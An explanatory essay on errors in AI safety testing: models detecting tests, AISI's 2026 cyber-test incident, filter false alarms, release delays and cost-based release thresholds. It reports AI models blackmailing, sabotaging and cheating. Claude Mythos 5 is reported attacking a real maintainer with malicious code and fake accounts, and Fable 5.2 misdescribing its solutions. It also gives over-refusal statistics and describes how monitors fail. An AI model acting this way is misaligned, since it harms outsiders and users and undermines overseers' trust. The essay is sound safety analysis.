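Claude Opus 4 looked more like Model A. In Anthropic's 2025 study, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because whatever made the model suspicious in a particular run may also have changed its behaviour directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear difference in the sabotage scene. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the other 8.

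Anthropic withheld some behaviour results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it considered them unrepresentative. That is defensible, since a reassuring result could miss bad behaviour if the model knows it is being watched, but it leaves outsiders without those results. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested.

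A better check is to change only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task over a couple of days, and the post calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first took the remaining reports of cheating for false alarms caused by grader mistakes, but then looked at the code and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

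OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a bias in the opposite direction. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so by this measure the tests made them look less safe than they were.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's real purpose improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning it would respect in ordinary work.

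This fits peralice's result better than it first appears to, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. What a model thinks the testers want may matter more than whether it recognises a test. The size of OpenAI's gap is somewhat uncertain, since real situations that look comparable to a test may still be easier. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will always behave as well as it can when it notices a test.

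In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the staging problem, but it may take a long time to catch rare misbehaviour.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's July 2026 cyber test inadvertently checked whether models misbehave only because they think it's a game. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

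Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggested that it took them for part of the exercise. In August AISI said it was unsure whether it had, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replays AISI then ran, which started just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no harm.

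After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run, with preparing an attack counted as continuing it. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The new information didn't reduce the attack rate, as it should have if Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional. A direct prohibition reduced the rate from 100% to 12%. Mythos 5 behaved as though anything its instructions didn't forbid was allowed, and it sometimes attacked despite the prohibition.

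The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one would have been right. Such suspicion was a big enough problem with GPT-6 Astra that AISI left the model out of the main replay results. In a larger set of simulated tests, Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools' output was fabricated. For Mythos 5 the figure was below 10%, so the same suspicion probably doesn't explain its behaviour. Its answers when questioned are weaker evidence, because they don't show what guided it while it worked.

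Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. It often inferred that the maintainer was a bot because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. It sometimes treated the correct year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that training may have rewarded such reasoning because it helps models complete tasks, but say their evidence is fairly indirect.

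Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives a similar account, blaming this incident and three of the company's own on poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the company's own incidents, Claude had a much better excuse for believing that nothing was real, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact left it online.

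Others put more of the blame on the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It told Cyber Daily that it had also misconfigured the task, leaving no apparent solution and pushing the models towards more extreme ideas. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* concludes that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy to set up for an attack. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by IT Brief UK, sees the behaviour as goal-seeking, though others saw it as an AI that "went rogue".

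These flaws explain why the models had the opportunity and a reason to look outside the test network, but they explain the difference between models less well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If that count covers the same 122 runs as AISI's total of ten, the other models took such actions in only one of 79. Some of them may have lacked the skill to get that far, but bad test design can't fully explain the incident when most models didn't attack anybody.

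AISI's larger evaluation supports this. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also examined the main reason the models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
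| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted practical problems with the attack, so its score could rise in a setting where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 usually held back on principle, at least according to its stated reasons.

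It is harder to say whether Anthropic's newer models have really improved. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a behaviour test in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the apparent improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't separate the two. Running the same challenges with their purpose disclosed, as Hsu and Arnesen did, would at least show how much the newer models' behaviour depends on knowing that purpose.

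Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, partly because models also mistake real use for simulation. OpenAI found signs of this mistake in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, the invented Model B, which misbehaves only when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, would misbehave in about one of every 660 real sessions.

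## What does a false alarm cost?

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. A filter that wrongly flags a student's biology question may pass it to a weaker model, which gives a slightly worse answer. If a government misreads a report about a model, everyone may lose access to that model for weeks. Companies publish a fair amount about how often their filters interrupt people, but much less about the harm those interruptions do.

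### Users who are refused help

Anthropic has published figures for several generations of its "constitutional classifiers", separate models that check questions and answers against written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version, tested on 5,000 real conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, at a moderate running cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer system, which ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, refused 0.05% of real queries and added 3.5% to the computing cost. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of queries it wrongly refused.

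Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had much stricter filters. When one of them fires, the system sends the request to a weaker Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%.

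The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In a small anonymous test on seconds0.pages.dev, the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 15 on computer security. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

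In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the filter. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. By then the original filter had been in force for about 40 days, not counting a period when the model was offline. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

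Those remaining blocks aren't false positives by Anthropic's definition, because the filter is meant to stop such requests whoever sends them. But a vaccine researcher with a harmless purpose still loses the help, so published false-positive rates leave out some of the help that people like this lose.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI test results that suggest how much users lose when a fallback model answers the questions Fable 5 refuses. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when its refused questions went to Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. So Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5 had refused them, and a user would have lost little. But the fallback was optional, and a developer who hadn't turned it on would have lost those answers.

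Even without a filter, models also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how several models did on biology requests when tested without filters. "Dual-use" requests could serve either good or harmful ends.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | Unsafe answers, severe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
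| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 refused twice as many harmless requests as GPT-5.2 and gave fewer unsafe answers. GPT-5.5 then refused far fewer harmless requests with almost no change in severe unsafe answers, so much of GPT-5.4's extra caution apparently did nothing to prevent them. That caution may have helped with dual-use requests, where unsafe answers rose again with GPT-5.5. These rates come from test prompts and don't show how often ordinary users are refused.

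OpenAI reports that the filters around GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test and 80.6% of the cyber cases. It also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models and can inconvenience harmless users. None of these figures measures how many harmless conversations the filters stop.

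### Ten million conversations

The base-rate problem from the 100-model example is far worse for a filter that checks millions of conversations, because very few of them are malicious. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 95 malicious conversations and flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 95 / 10,095, or 0.9%.

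A hypothetical second check reads only the flagged conversations. It confirms 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second check does so much better because malicious conversations are about 940 times as common among those it reads. It can also be slower and more careful, since it reads only about one conversation in 1,000. However, adding it raises the number of missed attacks from 5 to 10. Developers can offset this by making the first filter more sensitive and letting the second remove the extra false alarms.

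The second check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the innocent conversations, 2,000 innocent people would still be blocked and precision would be about 4%.

The first stage of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the whole system refuses 0.05%. If each query in the example above is treated as a conversation, the second stage would check 550,000 conversations and the system would refuse 5,000. At most 100 of those refused could be malicious, so precision couldn't exceed 2%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share of malicious conversations, but if it is close to one in 100,000, nearly everyone these filters stop is harmless.

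Checking less often can also raise precision. For fraud defences, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, such as before a large bank transfer, when attacks are more common and calling the customer back is a small inconvenience.

### Agents that keep getting interrupted

A coding agent can take dozens of actions in one session, so even a low error rate adds up quickly. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that check each proposed action against 23 rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Once the rules included examples of what they did and didn't cover, it interrupted 4.8%, and the share of hazards it caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. At these rates, a session of 50 harmless actions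 would have two or three interruptions instead of about 15.

The check took a median of 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. On new scenarios, interruptions fell from 25.0% to 6.7%, though the sample was only 60 harmless actions. The test cases were synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes a product of this kind. Still, the result fits Anthropic's experience with its biology filter, where clearer rules also removed many false alarms. Developers don't always have to accept more misses to get fewer false alarms.

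Other monitors look worse. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from existing agent monitors were about safe runs. The monitors gave true and false alarms similar scores, so raising the cut-off couldn't separate them. Test sets usually contain a higher share of unsafe runs than ordinary work does. If these did too, an even larger share of alarms would be false in real use.

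False alarms can also make a tool nearly unusable before an agent starts work. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious instructions in "skill" files, which coding agents load to learn new tasks. Two existing scanners flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of 1,500 harmless files. SkillGate's own scanner flagged 1.13%, though its developers ran the comparison.

Some safeguards require much more computing even when they raise no alarm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guards that predict the consequences of each action and block the action if those consequences look bad. On office-style digital tasks, agents with these guards used about 6.3 times as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra's score for following safety rules rose from 72.5 to 78.3, but its task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash became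 slightly safer on the same tasks with no drop in completion, so the guards increased computing more consistently than they reduced task completion.

### Researchers and defenders who lose a tool

Security work is the hardest to filter, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. According to Anthropic, anyone can use its public models to find flaws in their own code, but filters may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether a flaw is exploitable. Professionals can apply for versions with fewer blocks.

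OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests. It completed 2.0% for approved defenders, who used it without the outer filters, so the model's own training accounted for nearly all the refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95.0%.

This is not a false alarm rate of 98.5%, because some of the refusals may have been right. One request was for a tool to get round a Mac's password protection and decrypt the browser's cookies, which a thief would also want. Refusing a stranger may be right, but an authorised tester who is refused loses a day's work or more. There is no good measurement of that loss. A customer quoted by OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort, but that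 is partly because the model is more capable.

The filters' effect on defenders can change quickly. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards would interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often than earlier safeguards. The post also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same because some interruptions may have been justified. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws but not to write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

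### Thirteen days without GPT-5.6

The release of GPT-5.6 shows how caution applied to a whole model can delay public access. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies, each approved by the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release anyway, so the government's request may have caused less than 13 days of delay.

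Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials worried such models could find software flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. The restriction was formally voluntary. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies did not need permission to release a model and that the government had not given any.

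Everyone outside the approved group had to wait about two weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad among them, and says such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. They could still use GPT-5.5, so they only went without the newer model's advantages over it. OpenAI gives no estimate of what those advantages were worth.

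Later evidence supports part of the government's concern. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside. It also found universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in every round of its cyber safeguard tests, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

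However, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but couldn't turn them into a complete attack by itself. It also failed every run on Zero Energy, the hardened network that both Astra models broke into. OpenAI rated Sol below its Critical level. The concern was reasonable for weak targets but less so for well-defended ones.

It is unclear whether the delay reduced the risk. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but at launch AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones, so the problem that could have justified holding the model back remained when the restriction ended. Two weeks of extra testing may have made attacks harder, but the published results don't separate its effect from that of the testing OpenAI had already begun in early June.

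### A clearer false alarm, and an older delay

The Fable 5 case looks more like a false alarm. On 12 June, three days after its release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. But the security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that he saw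 no risk beyond those other public models also posed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

The filter had failed to block something it should have blocked, but it was a mistake to treat that failure as access to dangerous new abilities. That mistake had a lasting effect, because Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

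A much longer delay began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only the smallest version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

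Defenders of the staged release say it gave researchers time to study misuse and work on detecting machine-written text before the full model came out. They also say it got AI developers to think about the risks of publication. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and that the delay kept outside researchers from studying the model. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University released their own full-size version, so OpenAI controlled access for only about six months.

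The lack of misuse before November could mean that the delay worked or that there was little to prevent. The period after the full release is better evidence, because GPT-2 didn't lead to the large amounts of convincing fake news that people had feared. In hindsight, the concern looks exaggerated for that model. But the delay did little harm compared with a similar delay today, because GPT-2 wasn't a product that millions of people used for work.

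### Safety staff with less time for other risks

People who investigate a false alarm can't spend the same hours on a real danger. No one appears to have published a figure for how much safety work AI companies lose this way, though some of the reallocations are visible. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. It then spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and other companies. The staffing increase addressed a real danger, since the underlying model was very good at hacking, so the review is a better example of diverted work.

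In the filter example, spending five minutes on each of the 10,095 flagged conversations would take about 840 hours, while reviewing only the 190 that passed the second check would take about 16. Yan and colleagues tried to save reviewers' time by ranking alarms so that the likely false ones came first. When there was time to review only 5% of alarms, their method found a third more false ones than the best existing method, though this was only a handful more because there were just 510 alarms in total.

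Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity so that staff can deal with the worst first. The scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. Amazon's method would have scored low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. A common scale could also help governments decide when to act, although a company grading jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to grade them low.

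### Are these costs small and reversible?

Many false alarms do only limited harm, or harm that can be partly undone. A user whose question falls back to a weaker model usually gets a usable answer, and can rephrase the question if not. A company that releases a model two weeks late probably recovers much of the revenue. Filters also improve, as the 85% cut in biology fallbacks shows.

Strict filters can also prevent a delay that would do more harm than the false alarms. Anthropic says that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. A programmer was clearly better off with a model that blocked biology questions than with no model. A biologist got little from the early release, and so bore most of the burden of an arrangement that mainly helped other people.

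Delayed defences are harder to make up for. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that each flaw has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of being used in an attack until someone fixes it. Leaving 400 flaws open for 13 more days would then lead to about 0.5 extra attacks on average, and a later fix wouldn't undo the damage. This assumes that attackers don't get the model too. Releasing it to everyone could increase attacks, so the delay is most clearly harmful when it shuts out defenders to whom OpenAI could safely have given access.

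If a new drug would prevent 12,000 deaths a year, delaying it by a month means that about 1,000 people die whom it would have saved. But losing access to the best model for a month rarely delays a drug by that long, because clinical trials and manufacturing take years and researchers can use other models. There is no measured case of an AI filter delaying a treatment. Even a 1% chance of a one-month delay, though, would mean an expected loss of ten lives, which is much more serious than annoying a few users.

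Giving vetted professionals access can avoid much of this loss. Anthropic has since opened a programme that gives life scientists models with looser biology filters, and OpenAI has a similar one. These programmes don't help researchers who are waiting for approval or don't qualify.

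## Where should the threshold for release sit when tests err both ways?

After a safety test, a developer has to release the model or hold it back, and either choice can be wrong. The right threshold depends on how the harms of the two mistakes compare, and on how strong the test result is as evidence about the model's safety.

### A rule from two costs

Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence so far, that the model is dangerous. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm (holding back a safe model) and C_M the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous one). If correct decisions cost nothing, then

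expected cost of releasing = *p* × C_M

expected cost of holding = (1 − *p*) × C_FA

Holding is cheaper when the first line is larger than the second, which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The cut-off depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either mistake.

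A test result changes *p* through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety):

odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after a clearance = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones, and a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 8 and raises the probability to 29.6%, while a clearance multiplies the odds by 0.22 and lowers the probability to 1.2%. If the cut-off for release is a 4.8% probability of danger, the developer should hold the model after an alarm and release it after a clearance.

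If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 0.99%. Even a cleared model, at 1.2%, is above that. The developer should therefore hold the model whatever the result, so there is no point in running the test.

This table gives the expected cost of several policies, in units of one false alarm. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
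| Always release | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Always hold | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Follow the test (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 0.295 | 1.095 |
| Follow the same test with an easier trigger (95%, 60%) | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Follow a better test (95%, 90%) | 0.145 | 0.345 |

In the fourth row, the testers flag models at a lower score, so they catch more dangerous models but also wrongly flag many more safe ones. This is worthwhile when the loss from a miss is 100, but not when it is 20. The better test beats every other policy in both columns, by at least 0.15 when the loss is 20 and at least 0.285 when it is 100. So high stakes are a reason to improve the tests as well as to lower the thresholds.

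Eliminating the original test's false alarms wouldn't make it useful. It would still miss 20% of dangerous models, so a model it cleared would have about a 1.04% chance of being dangerous, just above the cut-off for a ratio of 100. Raising the test's sensitivity from 80% to 83% instead would make it useful, though only barely.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same rule to calculate how many tests are needed to clear a model for release. Its example is a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would do harm once in 100 attempts, 9,204 if it would do so once in 1,000, and 92,097 if once in 10,000. According to the paper, 915 tests is well within current practice and 92,097 is out of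 reach.

Those figures appear to assume that even a "safe" model causes harm half as often as an unsafe one. If a safe model never caused harm, 459 clean tests would be enough in the easiest case. Starting from a 5% probability of danger instead of even odds would cut the 915 tests to about 330. With either change, very rare failures would still take thousands of tests to rule out.

### Margins for measurement error

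Manufacturers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also known as JCGM 106, covers decisions about whether a product meets its specification when the measurement is imperfect. It calls the chance of accepting a bad item (a miss) the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one (a false alarm) the producer's risk.

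The usual remedy is a guard band, a gap between the limit the product has to meet and the limit the inspector applies. In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors that should be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500, and 10 in every 100 are not. The inspector accepts only those that measure within 0.18 ohms. Of every 100 resistors, the inspector accepts 83 good ones and one bad one, and rejects seven good ones and nine bad ones. About 1% of the accepted resistors are bad, and 44% of the rejected ones are good.

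A guard band can also reduce false alarms. If police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, they should issue a ticket only when it reads 107 km/h or more. This protects innocent drivers but lets some speeding drivers go.

People can easily lose track of how many good items a margin rejects. In another of the guide's examples, 4.2% of a factory's ball bearings are faulty, and the manufacturer wants faulty bearings that pass inspection to make up no more than 0.1% of production. A guard band achieves this with a producer's risk of about 7.5%. The guide describes that risk as 75 good bearings in every 1,000 rejected, but its formula gives 75 in every 1,000 made. About 116 in every 1,000 made are rejected, so nearly two-thirds of the rejected bearings are good.

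The direction of the safety margin can decide whether an AI model is released. METR's time-horizon interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. A company with a danger threshold of 40 hours would have held the model back if it released only models whose whole interval was below 40. The same company would have released it under a rule that restricted only models whose whole interval was above 40. Both rules account for the uncertainty, so a company that promises to "take measurement error into account" hasn't said which one it will use.

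The threshold again depends on the cost ratio. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) derives the same cut-off as above and treats guard bands as a rough approximation to it. A fixed margin is simpler to apply, but it can be far too wide or too narrow if nobody has checked it against the costs.

With a given instrument, a wider margin reduces one error but increases the other, while better measurement can reduce both. In one of OIML's calculations, an instrument five times as precise cuts the consumer's risk from 0.1% to 0.04% and the producer's risk from 1.5% to 0.07%, with no guard band.

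The method has a serious limit for AI. The guide assumes the inspector has already corrected for every known systematic error, so the margin only has to cover what remains. No margin based on repeated runs of the original test would have covered the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score when it got better scaffolding.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this kind of shortfall. They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators report the highest level at which any test succeeds. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with sensitivity *k*, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

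1 − e^(−*k* × distance past the threshold)

In Bova and colleagues' analysis, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed the alert level is zero when it has only just crossed, and rises as the model becomes more dangerous. To have an 80% chance of noticing by the time a model reaches the dangerous level, evaluators need to set the alert about 1.6/*k* below that level, where *k* is the density of tests. This is a good argument for early alerts, and it shows that denser testing allows a narrower margin. But the analysis also assumes that tests never overstate how dangerous a model is, which rules out false alarms. It can therefore show the benefit of a wider margin but not the drawbacks.

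### What drug regulators trade off

Drug regulators face the same two errors, and have much better data on what each one costs. The usual US standard allows a 2.5% chance that a trial will lead to approval of a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked which error rate would do the least total harm for each disease. (Statisticians call approving a useless drug a false positive. For AI, the matching error is a miss, because in both cases something that should have stayed off the market gets out.)

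"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" estimates what chance of approving an ineffective drug a trial should allow, given the harm of also rejecting drugs that work. The standard is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, the paper found that the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard. The best rate is higher for pancreatic cancer because a patient who is likely to die soon loses little by trying a drug that doesn't work and a great deal by missing one that does.

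In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) score the harm of each disease from its deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and score the harm of side effects in the same way. Side effects score 0.07, pancreatic cancer 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. So for pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is somewhat less bad than approving a useless one. They assume that half of the drugs work.

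Their calculation also accounts for the delay that testing causes, since each extra participant makes everybody else wait longer for a working drug. The best trial for pancreatic cancer, the deadlier disease, therefore has 1,027 people in each group, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer. Both trials would still detect a working drug about 98% of the time.

If AI worked the same way, using a single error rate for all evaluations would be a mistake. Society loses more when a company holds back a model that helps hospitals find security flaws than when it holds back one that writes slightly better marketing copy. An evaluator might reasonably accept weaker evidence of safety for the first model if the two were comparably dangerous. They may not be, since a model that finds flaws for hospitals can also find them for attackers.

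The analogy with drug approval is weaker for the harm done by a mistaken release. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus never agreed to the risk. Drug researchers can also estimate how many drugs work from a long record of past trials, but nobody has a comparable record for dangerous AI models.

Regulators have been slow to adopt this approach even for drugs. The FDA published guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026, and the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticizes it because the first design method it gives is still calibration to a fixed false-positive rate.

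### Between release and refusal

So far the developer has had only two choices. A third can change the answer, including in the case where the test was useless.

Suppose a company can offer limited access to vetted users. If the model is safe, this loses 30% as much benefit as holding it back, because many of the people who would benefit most can still use it. If the model is dangerous, limited access does 10% as much harm as a full release. These figures are again invented, and a miss counts as a loss of 100.

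| Result of the test | Full release | Limited access | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (29.6% chance of danger) | 29.6 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
| Clearance (1.2% chance of danger) | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

After an alarm, the company should still hold the model back, but after a clearance, limited access is by far the best choice. A test too weak to justify a full release may therefore still justify a partial one. The test now affects the decision, and following it has an expected loss of 0.45, compared with 0.95 for always holding the model back.

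This depends on the 10% being roughly right. Vetting may fail, or somebody may steal the model. If the approved users are just the company's largest customers, limited access may not reach the people with the most to gain.

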